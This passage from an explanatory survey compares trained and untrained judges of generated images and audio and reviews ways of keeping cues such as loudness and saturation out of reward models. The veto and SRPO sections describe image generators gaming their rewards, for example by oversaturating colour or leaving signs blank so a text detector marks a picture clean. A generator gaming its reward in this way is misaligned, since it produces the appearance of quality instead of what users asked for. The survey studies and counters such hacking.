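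The original paper, *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003), reports 256 untrained listeners and 12 trained ones. Differences between the loudspeakers stood out from random variation 3 to 27 times as clearly in the trained panel's ratings as in those of the other groups. "Untrained" meant only having no training in listening tests. The untrained group included audio retailers and professional reviewers, so it was not a sample of the general public.

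Headphone tests gave a similar result. Listeners in four countries compared three commercial headphones with a reference tuned to imitate a good loudspeaker in a good room. On average they preferred the reference, which followed the audio company Harman's target curve. Acoustics Today (2022) reports remarkably consistent preferences across 11 groups of trained and untrained listeners. It counts 283 people, while the abstract of *The Influence of Listeners' Experience, Age, and Culture on Headphone Sound Quality* gives 238. Most of the listeners worked for Harman, but the test hid which headphone they were hearing.

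Training mattered more when listeners could adjust the sound themselves. Olive (2015), in *Factors that Influence Listeners' Preferred Bass and Treble Levels in Headphones*, gave 249 people bass and treble controls on an accurate headphone. Younger and less experienced listeners added more of both. Olive explains that the products in the earlier tests differed in faults such as resonances, and that people tend to pick the most neutral of such products. Personal taste has more influence when those faults are gone and listeners adjust only the tone.

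That explanation matters for generated pictures and clips because saturation and volume are like tone controls. Two groups can agree that a generator draws hands badly and still disagree about how saturated its pictures should be.

Even with tone controls, trained and untrained listeners don't always differ in the same direction. In a later test of 31 headphones, researchers sorted 130 listeners by their preferences. According to Acoustics Today, 30 per cent of the trained listeners were in a class that preferred 4 to 6 dB more bass than the Harman target, compared with 10 per cent of the untrained. A quarter of the untrained listeners, and none of the trained ones, preferred less bass than the target. Sex may explain some of this, because only 4 per cent of women were in the extra-bass class and the trained listeners may have been mostly men.

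None of these tests varied loudness or compression. According to *The perception of hyper-compression by mastering engineers*, mastering engineers have condemned very heavy compression for its audible faults. In tests by Ronan and colleagues, untrained listeners could not hear limiting of up to 12 dB, so part of the gap between the groups comes from what they can hear rather than what they like.

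### How far professional designers agree with one another

For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten graphic designers with 4 to 10 years of experience and divided them into two panels of five. The designers compared pairs of pictures from four recent generators, without knowing which generator had made each picture. Each comparison used one of nine criteria, such as colour harmony, typography or accurate placement of the requested elements. Each criterion had 80 prompts.

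| Votes of the five designers | Share of comparisons | Share if all five chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 6% |
| 4–1 | 36% | 31% |
| 3–2 | 47% | 63% |

The designers clearly agreed more than chance, but not by much. Zhu and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two people order alike minus the share they order differently. The average over the nine criteria was 0.15, so two designers ordered about 58 per cent of pairs alike. Colour harmony was lowest at 0.10, or 55 per cent of pairs. The highest was 0.22, for whether the requested text appeared correctly in the image, which is closer to a matter of fact.

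A similar calculation for ordinary annotators in the HPS v2 test data gave 0.30, or 65 per cent. Those annotators compared different pictures from different generators, and some pictures are easier to rank than others, so this doesn't show that they are better judges.

The paper suggests 74 per cent as a ceiling for any scorer, because that is how often a single designer sides with the panel's majority. But that majority includes the designer's own vote, so even if all five designers chose at random, each would side with it 69 per cent of the time. Without the designer's own vote, and with a 2–2 tie among the others counted as half, the vote shares above imply about 60 per cent.

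The public scorers look less inadequate against that figure. HPS v2.1 matched the designers' majority 54 per cent of the time, PickScore 52 per cent and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor 50 per cent. A small network trained on the designers' votes reached 61 per cent, about the rate expected of another designer.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the designers share one weak order of preference, with individual noise on top, and do not form camps. They point out that the majority rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle they expect rival camps to produce. But camps can exist without such cycles. If three designers always rank muted pictures first and two always rank vivid ones first, the majority follows the three. The positive τ rules out camps with completely opposite rankings, but not camps that differ mainly over colour.

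Designers' explanations of their choices suggest that such differences exist. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, had 20 professional designers compare 600 pairs of generated app screens. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62 per cent of the time. Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had divided the group almost evenly. Some described light, neutral themes as legible and trustworthy, while others praised darker or more saturated palettes as premium or expressive. A model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on 20 times as many choices from the whole group.

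Trained judges agree far more often when one option is plainly bad. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), three experts judged 250 pairs, each with a good and a bad example, and agreed completely on the book, brand and technology pairs. Professionals would probably also agree that a harbour image with neon-orange faces is bad, but disagree about a version with 20 per cent more chroma.

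*DesignTaste* compares generated images with professional work, but it doesn't show whether trained judges disagree, because no designers voted. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning designs, gave them to six generators, and had one AI model score the results beside the originals. On posters, all six generators scored higher than the award winners for visual organisation, by 6 to 13 points out of 100, and lower for originality, by 6 to 16 points. If the AI judge is right, a generator can make tidier posters than professionals but with less original ideas. The judge may instead overrate tidiness, and only designers' votes could settle which explanation is correct.

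### Four grounds for calling a popular choice an error

Since professionals agree so weakly on colour, their dislike of a picture is a poor test of whether the public is mistaken. It is more useful to ask how people came to choose the vivid picture or the louder clip. There are four reasons to discount such a choice:

- The cue has nothing to do with the question people were answering.
- They would not have chosen that version without the other one beside it.
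- The preference would disappear after longer use, or once the two versions were matched.
- The choice goes against what the user requested.

Whether colour is relevant depends on what people are judging. Pick-a-Pic users chose the image they preferred, and vivid colour is a good reason to prefer one, though it would be a bad reason to say that an image follows the prompt more closely. The purpose of a picture also matters. Image Engineering's *From Measurements to Perception* (2026) describes a study in which experts, lay viewers and security professionals judged when changes in chroma, noise and other properties made an image unacceptable. The security professionals tolerated much worse pictures than would be acceptable for photography, as long as they could still recognise faces and number plates.

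A preference for louder sound is harder to defend as a judgement of naturalness or speech quality. Turning up a voice doesn't make it more natural, but the listeners tested by Huo and colleagues leaned towards the louder clip when asked about either quality. Croghan's non-musicians made a clearer mistake when they misjudged which versions of a song had the larger changes in loudness, because that question has a right answer.

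People seem to prefer more saturated colour even without comparing two versions side by side, though comparison may strengthen the preference. The psychology students in the painting experiment saw one picture at a time and still rated the saturated versions slightly higher. They saw both versions during the session, so some may have remembered the duller one. Reymond and colleagues did not include a side-by-side condition to test whether direct comparison increases the effect.

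In audio, the way listeners compare sounds can completely change the result. *Interaction between Loudspeakers and Room Acoustics Influences Loudspeaker Preferences* (Olive and Martens, 2007) describes an earlier experiment with loudspeakers in four rooms. At first, the room had no significant effect on which loudspeakers listeners preferred. When recordings let listeners switch instantly between rooms, the room dominated their preferences and the loudspeaker had no effect.

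Listeners had apparently adapted to each room when they stayed in it, and could not when they kept switching. Something similar probably happens with volume, since people soon get used to a moderate level. But in Olive and Martens' own experiment with 23 listeners, changing rooms more often made no significant difference to preferences. So adaptation may not cancel every difference that a quick comparison reveals. AI judges mostly stopped favouring louder speech when they scored single clips, but that doesn't show that people would do the same.

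There is little direct evidence on whether a taste for vivid colour lasts with longer viewing. The psychology students' ratings after a tenth of a second correlated at about 0.83 with their ratings after unlimited viewing. The art students' ratings were less stable, with correlations of about 0.7. Both groups typically spent about a minute or less on each picture, including answering the questions, so these correlations don't show whether ratings would hold after years of living with a picture.

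The nearest thing to a test of repeated viewing is *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013). Participants repeatedly saw paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages and landscapes whose work critics often dismiss as kitsch, and by the respected Victorian painter John Everett Millais. Their liking fell for the Kinkades but not for the Millais paintings. Meskin and colleagues propose, as a rough test of bad art, that people like it less the more they see it.

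The two painters differ in much more than colour, so this result can't show that saturation caused the decline. For a follow-up, the researchers also considered Armen Eloyan, another supposedly bad painter, but dropped his work because they had started to like it. If researchers leave out every bad painter whose work they come to like, the paintings left in the proposed test will tend to confirm the theory.

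Matching gives a much clearer answer for compressed sound, because mild limiting lost its advantage once Croghan matched the loudness. Listeners could have had the volume they wanted by turning up the original.

Colour has no equivalent of this test. The listener sets the playback level, so it is not part of the recording, but saturation is part of the picture. Giving two versions the same saturation would remove the difference people were judging. Television viewers can adjust their screens, but few would do so for each picture.

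Longer use may also favour compression. Kirk's experiment on frequency ranges suggests that years of loud pop could create a taste for heavy limiting. If so, that taste would pass the test of longer use, even though it started as a side effect of labels competing to be loudest.

### When the user asked for an ugly picture

The best evidence of error comes from cases where a scorer favours the popular look over an explicit request. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that tuning every generator to a single average taste takes control away from users who want something else, such as clashing colours, poor lighting, blur or negative emotions. The paper calls such requests "anti-aesthetic".

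The test of the scorers started with 300 ordinary captions. A language model added two to four supposedly bad qualities to each, and generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered caption. A large vision-language model labelled which picture better matched the altered caption, and its ratings agreed well with human ones. The table shows how often each scorer gave the better match a higher score.

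| Model | Better match scored higher |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP learned to match pictures with text and had no training on preferences. Their results show that even fairly small models can interpret such prompts. HPSv3 chose the wrong picture more than half the time.

A test with faces gave a similar result. The researchers used an image editor to make happy faces angry, fearful or sad, changing as little else in the picture as possible. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one only 19 per cent of the time. The figures were 32 per cent for fear and 44 per cent for sadness.

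HPSv3 also penalised real photographs that were deliberately rough. Guo and colleagues selected 2,928 contest photographs with qualities such as grain, motion blur or extreme exposure, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. When the prompt requested the rough style, HPSv3 still scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

The clean pictures were all generated and the rough ones were all photographs, so HPSv3 may partly have been rewarding the look of generated images. But that would not explain why the gap was about 8 points for deliberate blur and 13.2 for the worn look of old film, so the style itself must account for much of the penalty.

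Training can pass this preference on to a generator. With a version of FLUX tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP, the altered prompt, which asked for the unusual style, produced a better match than the original caption only about 36 per cent of the time.

These tests combine several unpopular qualities, so they don't isolate the effect of saturation. The case where HPSv3 preferred a colour picture for a black-and-white request is more directly about colour, but it is only one example. The speech and music experiments didn't test whether a louder version still scores higher when the request is for something quiet, such as a whispered lullaby.

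Guo and colleagues argue that, of these qualities, only lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers often use even that on purpose. They also respond to the objection that a product has to please most of its users. They accept that a generator may follow the general taste by default, but not when the user has asked for something else.

A more serious objection, from their own results, is that popular taste is compatible with following the prompt. PickScore was trained on ordinary users' votes and still scored the requested picture higher 85 per cent of the time. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did not become significantly worse at following the altered prompts after training on PickScore. The commercial generators Nano Banana and GPT-Image make conventionally attractive pictures and also follow requests for unattractive ones. The fault may therefore lie in how much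 weight a particular scorer gives to popular taste and to the prompt.

That objection refutes the broad claim that learning a popular taste must narrow what users can get. The narrower claim still holds, because HPSv3 does give pictures lower scores for looking the way the user asked. Training on PickScore also had a drawback, since it made the rough pictures more conventionally attractive. Within the FLUX family, FLUX Krea followed the altered prompts best, and its makers had tuned it to their own taste instead of an average.

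### What speaks for the popular taste

Most people who look at phone photographs, posters and generated pictures are untrained. A scorer that rewarded what designers like would serve these viewers worse wherever their taste differs from the designers', and its developers would also have to choose which designers to follow. Reymond and colleagues suggest setting the saturation of a reproduction according to its use. A museum could reasonably print a souvenir postcard in more vivid colour than a plate in a scholarly catalogue.

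Professional taste is also partly convention. Guo and colleagues point out that Fauvism and Expressionism were rejected before they were recognised. Both movements used strong, unnatural colour, and a scorer trained on professional opinion in 1905 might well have given Fauvist paintings low scores.

Vetting annotators against professional artists did not prevent HPSv3's narrow taste either. Annotators had to reach 80 per cent agreement with the artists to take part, and the model was trained only on pairs on which the annotators agreed almost completely. These rules remove careless votes, but they also remove pictures that divide people, which are often unconventional.

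Moderate enhancement can also be an improvement. The psychology students found the more saturated paintings more interesting and less boring, and the art students liked them about as much as the originals. For a mixed audience, that is a gain, although some viewers found the enhanced paintings slightly confusing. These results don't show that the pictures FLUX produced after its HPS v2 training collapsed are acceptable, because nobody in these experiments preferred anything so extreme.

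Compression can be defended similarly, since the listeners tested by Campbell and colleagues preferred gentle compression of each instrument even at matched loudness. But this finding does not justify heavy limiting of a whole mix.

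## How to keep the cues out of the reward

Loudness is the easiest cue to remove. If researchers set every clip to the same loudness before people vote, and again before the reward model scores it, a generator can't raise its reward by turning up the volume. Colour and contrast are harder to remove because they are part of the picture, and viewers may have good reason to like more of them. The largest reported improvement for images came from subtracting one score from another during training, but the evidence for it comes from trained annotators whose instructions listed oversaturated colours as a fault.

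### Matching what voters compare

Suppose one song measures −9 LUFS and another −18 LUFS, and both have peaks at −1 dBFS. Turning the first down by 9 dB matches their loudness without changing either recording in any other way. Raising the second to −14 LUFS would put its peaks at +3 dBFS, so the software would have to clip or limit them, and voters would be comparing a processed recording with an unprocessed one. Matching downwards is safer, as is giving voters a single volume control for both clips.

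No meter matches perceived loudness exactly, as Croghan's experiment showed. Researchers could correct for this by adding a random level difference of up to 1 dB between the clips in each pair and recording it. They could then estimate from the votes how much each decibel affects listeners' preferences, and subtract that effect when fitting the reward.

If a reward model is trained only on clips matched for loudness, the votes don't determine how it will score clips that differ in volume. The training program therefore has to match the generator's clips in the same way before scoring them. It should match LUFS, a measure of perceived loudness, rather than peak level, because a generator can make its clips louder at the same peak level by compressing them. After matching, the score can't reflect whether a lullaby came out too loud, but this is a small loss because listeners set the volume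 themselves.

Matching colour is less straightforward. Suppose voters care only about how well a picture is drawn, and one generator's pictures are 1 point better drawn and 0.5 points more colourful than another's. A scorer that adds a × drawing and b × colour has to predict a gap of 1:

a + 0.5b = 1

The correct answer is a = 1 and b = 0, but a = 0 and b = 2 fits equally well, and a scorer with those values rewards only colour. If researchers show only pairs with equal chroma, the colour term cancels and the votes determine that a = 1, but they don't constrain b, which keeps its initial value.

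Matched pairs need a second set of votes, on copies of the same picture at several saturation levels, from well below the level people like to well above it. These votes would train the scorer to recognise which level people like most. Estimating one preference to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,100 votes, so five steps in saturation would take about 5,500, far fewer than the 798,090 choices behind HPS v2. The votes should cover many scenes, since the best amount of colour depends on the subject.

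Researchers can match the chroma of two pictures in a pair by editing one, which may spoil it, or they can discard pairs that differ too much. Discarding pairs loses useful votes, such as those between a colour picture and a black-and-white one when the user asked for black and white. No public image scorer appears to have used pairs matched in colour and contrast, so the benefit is untested.

### Narrower questions and trained panels

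Asking a narrower question does not reliably keep these cues out of people's ratings. Mannering and colleagues found that people asked about fidelity still favoured attractive faces, and Huo and colleagues found that people asked about naturalness still favoured louder speech.

Giving annotators a list of specific faults may work better than giving them a single word such as "fidelity". *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a marking guide that named oily surfaces, oversaturated colours, abnormal highlights along edges and overly simple textures. Each fault lowered a picture's realism rating by one level, and an obvious fault meant a fail. Such a guide draws attention to faults that annotators might miss in a quick vote, but it also builds in its writers' view of how much colour is too much.

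Trained judges notice artefacts that others overlook, but the designers in the *TASTE* study barely agreed about colour harmony. Labels from trained judges are therefore more useful for finding clipped colours and halos than for deciding how vivid a picture should be. A developer who wants consistent colour ratings needs judges with similar taste.

### FLUX.1 Krea and a deliberately one-sided taste

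The image-generation company Krea chose its judges on that principle. It worked with Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, on a generator released on 31 July 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. The announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls the generator "opinionated" and presents it as a way to avoid the oversaturated "AI look".

According to *FLUX 1 Krea*, a summary of Krea's technical report, Krea started from an early version of FLUX that did not yet have the AI look, trained it on hand-picked pictures, and then ran several rounds of preference training. The annotators knew the generator's current weaknesses, and Krea deliberately collected choices that followed one artistic direction. Krea found that fewer than a million examples were enough for good results.

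Krea's explanation, quoted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), is that mixing different aesthetic tastes is "almost adversarial". If one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a generator tuned to both will please neither. The same can happen with colour. If one person likes saturation best at 0.8 times the original and another at 1.4, and each person's liking falls off as in the earlier utility formula, their average liking peaks at 1.1. Each would choose that compromise over their own favourite only 29 per cent of the time.

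Averaging tastes explains bland pictures better than garish ones. The compromise at 1.1 is less vivid than the second person wanted, so averaging can't by itself push colour past what anyone likes. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* reports that the faults Krea found after training on public preference data were symmetry, soft textures and bland composition, none of which is oversaturation. Krea also criticised the LAION-Aesthetics predictor for favouring bright images, which is closer to oversaturation.

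Black Forest Labs reports that people liked the new generator about as much as the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro]. But the starting model, the hand-picked pictures and the preference data all differed from those of other generators, so the result can't show how much the one-sided votes contributed. Guo and colleagues found that FLUX Krea followed requests for unconventional pictures better than the rest of the FLUX family, which is the best evidence that a narrow taste need not limit users.

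Krea kept the approach for its next generator. Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, say that staff who know the model's quirks supplied all the human preference labels. They also report that high saturation was common in versions of the generator saved before the team trained it on a small set of hand-picked pictures. That step came before any preference training, so votes and reward models can't have caused the saturation.

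The hand-picked pictures helped reduce the saturation. Lee and colleagues also removed AI-generated pictures from the initial training data, used aesthetic scores only to drop extremely poor images, and ran reinforcement learning without guidance. The drawbacks are the labour of choosing and judging pictures, and a default look that reflects the taste of one company's staff.

### Random colour changes in the Arena reward model

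Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people compare AI outputs, took nearly the opposite approach to data. In October 2026 its researchers described a reward model fitted to about 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses it as its preference model.

While training the reward model, the program randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of every picture by up to 5 per cent either way. It also shifts the hue slightly and adds faint noise. The recorded vote stays the same, so small differences in colour become a less reliable guide to the winner.

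How much the model learns from this depends on the size of the changes. The table shows saturation changes of two sizes applied to the harbour pair, in which 70 per cent of people preferred the copy with 30 per cent more saturation.

| Random change | Original's saturation | Vivid copy's saturation | Copy still more saturated | More saturated picture wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.3 | 100% | 70% |
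| Up to 5% | 0.95–1.05 | 1.24–1.37 | 100% | 70% |
| Up to 50% | 0.5–1.5 | 0.65–1.95 | 72% | 59% |

Random changes of up to 5 per cent in each picture's saturation can only reverse differences of up to about 10 per cent. They can't hide a difference of 30 per cent, so the model can still learn that vivid pictures win. If one generator's pictures are always 2 per cent more saturated than another's, the changes reverse the order about a third of the time, which makes it harder for the model to recognise a generator by its colours.

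Changing chroma by up to 50 per cent would weaken the colour cue considerably, but it would also erase legitimate differences. Suppose a user asks for a faded photograph and picks the paler of two pictures. If the program then makes that picture more vivid than the other, the model learns that vivid colour suits a request for fading. A truly black-and-white picture is safer because its chroma is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

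In audio, the equivalent is a random change of volume. It can be much larger without this cost, provided that it doesn't cause clipping.

The published results don't show whether the colour changes helped. The researchers tested the number of votes and several ways of combining rewards, but never trained the reward model without the colour changes. They examined 205 failures of a generator trained with their reward model and identified two recurring problems, garbled text and a drift towards photographic realism. Oversaturation wasn't a recurring problem, but that could be because of the colour changes, the other rewards or the base model, FLUX.2-dev.

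### Cancelling the reward for a known exploit

The Arena recipe combines the preference score with two checklists for the picture, one of things the prompt requested and one of things the user didn't want. It also has detectors for the two recurring problems.

A detector can veto the preference reward. The program first normalises that reward to z, its distance from the average in standard deviations. It then sets v to 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit, and to 0 otherwise:

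reward after veto = z − v × max(z, 0)

| Preference reward z | Exploit found | Reward after veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0 |
| −0.8 | Yes | −0.8 |

The veto removes any benefit from the exploit but gives no bonus for avoiding it. An ordinary penalty can unintentionally give such a bonus. If half the pictures contain garbled text and the program normalises the detector's outputs like the other rewards, every clean picture gains a point. The generator could then earn reward by making pictures that the detector marks as clean, for example by leaving signs blank.

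With the Arena reward model, pictures from the veto version beat those from the original generator 63 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when the detectors added or subtracted reward. The AI model Gemini 3.5 Flash judged both comparisons. The veto worked better when each detector applied only to relevant prompts, because photographic realism is a fault in a cartoon but not in a portrait photograph.

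The final generator gained 69 points on Arena's public leaderboard, where people vote without knowing which system made which picture. On the usual Elo scale, that means it would beat the original about 60 per cent of the time. Most of this gain came before the veto:

| Version of FLUX.2-dev | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1132.8 |
| Preference and checklist rewards, no veto | 1190.3 |
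| Average of the weights trained with and without the veto | 1202.1 |

The last step added 12 points, which is less than the reported uncertainty of about 13 points in a single score. In Gemini's comparisons, the version with the veto was no better overall than the one without it. The veto version won more often on faithfulness and clean text but less often on composition and style, which is probably why averaging the two versions helped.

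The leaderboard is a fair test of what its users like, but it is a weak test for excessive colour because the reward model learned from votes cast on the same leaderboard. If those voters like vivid pictures, a generator could score higher because it became more vivid.

The preference reward also needed the checklists, even though it was based on five million votes. When the researchers optimised for it alone, Gemini preferred the trained generator only 51 per cent of the time, and the pictures followed the prompt less and less closely.

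No single level of saturation is right for every scene, so a veto for oversaturation would probably need to compare each new picture with one the original generator made from the same prompt, as the detector for photographic drift does. This would require an extra comparison per picture, and the generator could still add colour up to the level that triggers the veto.

### Mixing rewards with opposite biases

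If one scorer favours too much colour and another too little, adding their rewards might produce a reasonable result. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *DanceGRPO*, adding CLIP as a second reward after finding that training on HPS v2.1 alone produced unnatural, "oily" pictures. The two scorers use different scales, so the program normalises each reward within its group before summing them.

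| Training of FLUX | HPS v2.1 | CLIP | Requested objects and attributes correct (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

The mixture kept more than half of the gain in HPS and reversed the loss in prompt following. The increase in CLIP is unsurprising because CLIP was part of the reward, but GenEval was not part of it. *E-GRPO* (2026) uses the same mixture, also to avoid oversaturated pictures. But Wang and colleagues still found some oversaturation when they combined the two scorers.

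Shen and colleagues argue that mixing rewards only trades one fault for another. They say CLIP's tendency towards underexposed pictures offsets HPS v2.1's towards oversaturated ones, but the mixture changes the size of the rewards, not their direction. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They extend it to penalties for straying from the original generator, which also take time to tune.

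Mixing two scorers can change the direction of training, so the criticism of mixing is wrong if taken literally. Suppose that one training step on HPS adds 3 units of colour and 1 of quality, while a step on CLIP removes 1 unit of colour and adds 0.5 of quality and 1 of blur. With a weight of 1 on HPS and 3 on CLIP, the colour cancels and quality rises by 2.5, but blur also rises by 3. A single weight can cancel one bias, but it also adds the second scorer's other faults in proportion to that weight.

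Ba and colleagues saw blur and lost detail when they optimised generators against CLIP. If several scorers are mixed, the right weight for each may differ between a foggy harbour and a tropical sunset. Mixing also can't correct a fault that every scorer misses, such as the broken objects that led Hong and colleagues to build ArtifactReward. Pairwise rewards don't remove a bias that the judge shows consistently.

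### Subtracting two scores for the same picture

Shen and colleagues describe biases in reward models that have little to do with the prompt. HPS v2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple and ImageReward to overexposed areas. These descriptions come from looking at pictures, not from measuring colour. Their method, SRPO (semantic relative preference optimisation), is meant to remove such biases.

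The program scores each picture twice. It adds a wanted description, such as "realistic photo", to the prompt for the first score and an unwanted one, such as "CG render" (computer graphics), for the second. The reward is the first score minus the second. For scorers built like CLIP, which multiply a list of numbers for the picture by one for the text, this is

reward = picture × (wanted text − unwanted text)

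Anything that raises both scores equally cancels. Suppose, as an illustration, that a scorer adds 0.06 for vivid colour whatever the prompt.

| Picture | Score as "realistic photo" | Score as "CG render" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| More vivid, equally photographic | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| More vivid, looks computer-generated | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

An ordinary reward would score both vivid pictures above the original. SRPO scores the first the same as the original and the second lower. It therefore replaces a hidden preference with one the developer has chosen, and a developer who chose "vivid" as the wanted description would get more colour. The bias also cancels fully only if it is equally strong for both descriptions, which Shen and colleagues did not measure.

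They also suggest a version modelled on guidance, which takes the second score and adds k times the difference. This version doesn't cancel the shared bias. With k = 5, the original picture in the table gets 0.15 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.40 and the equally photographic vivid one gets 0.46, so the whole bonus of 0.06 remains, though it matters less because the difference is multiplied by 5.

SRPO also changes which steps of generation receive the reward. Shen and colleagues call this part of the method Direct-Align and tested it separately. Methods that pass the score's gradient into the generator usually train only the last steps, which settle texture and colour. Direct-Align adds known noise to a picture so that it can be recovered accurately from an early step, and gives the late steps less weight. When Shen and colleagues removed that weighting, the pictures became oversaturated.

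All the trained generators in the next table started from FLUX.1-dev and used HPS v2.1 as the scorer. Ten trained annotators and three experts judged pictures for 500 prompts. The last three columns show how often a picture received the top rating, "excellent".

| Training | HPS v2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL (Xu and colleagues' gradient method) | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
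| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

DanceGRPO raised the HPS score from 0.289 to 0.297, but the share of pictures rated excellent overall fell from 5.3 to 3.7 per cent. ReFL and Direct-Align also raised the score and lowered that share. SRPO left the score unchanged, yet its pictures were rated excellent overall more than five times as often as the original generator's. Direct-Align did poorly on its own, so most of SRPO's improvement came from the subtraction.

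The fall under DanceGRPO is small, but the gain from SRPO is too large to be chance. Part of that gain may come from a close match between the training and the test. The wanted description was about realism, and under the marking guide, oily surfaces and oversaturated colours lowered the realism rating. A picture also had to be excellent in every respect to be rated excellent overall, so a generator that fixed one common fault could improve its overall rating greatly. The annotators were trained, and untrained viewers might have been more forgiving of a glossy picture. The ratings show that the pictures became more realistic, but the study didn't measure saturation before and after training, so it is unclear how much of the change was in colour.

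Subtracting the scores could also have weakened prompt following, because both texts contain the user's prompt and the subtraction cancels much of the reward for matching it. In practice, SRPO lowered the GenEval score only slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665, while DanceGRPO lowered it to 0.585. SRPO also needed about 5 GPU-hours of training, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO.

The method depends on the scorer recognising the added words. "Painting", the most frequent style word in the HPS training data, worked best, while the rarer "cyberpunk" left grid-like artefacts. The method can't work with predictors that ignore the prompt, such as LAION-Aesthetics. For these, Shen and colleagues subtract the score of a slightly noisy copy of the picture, and report that this also reduced reward hacking.

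Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the HPS v2.1 score of a glossy picture. They trained a program to find a similar adjustment to the scorer's numerical representation of the prompt, instead of choosing words by hand. The program keeps the generator fixed and looks for the adjustment that gives the generator's existing pictures the highest adjusted score. This step uses no new human votes. The adjustment may therefore work partly by keeping the generator close to the pictures it already makes, which would limit added colour but preserve any excess already in them.
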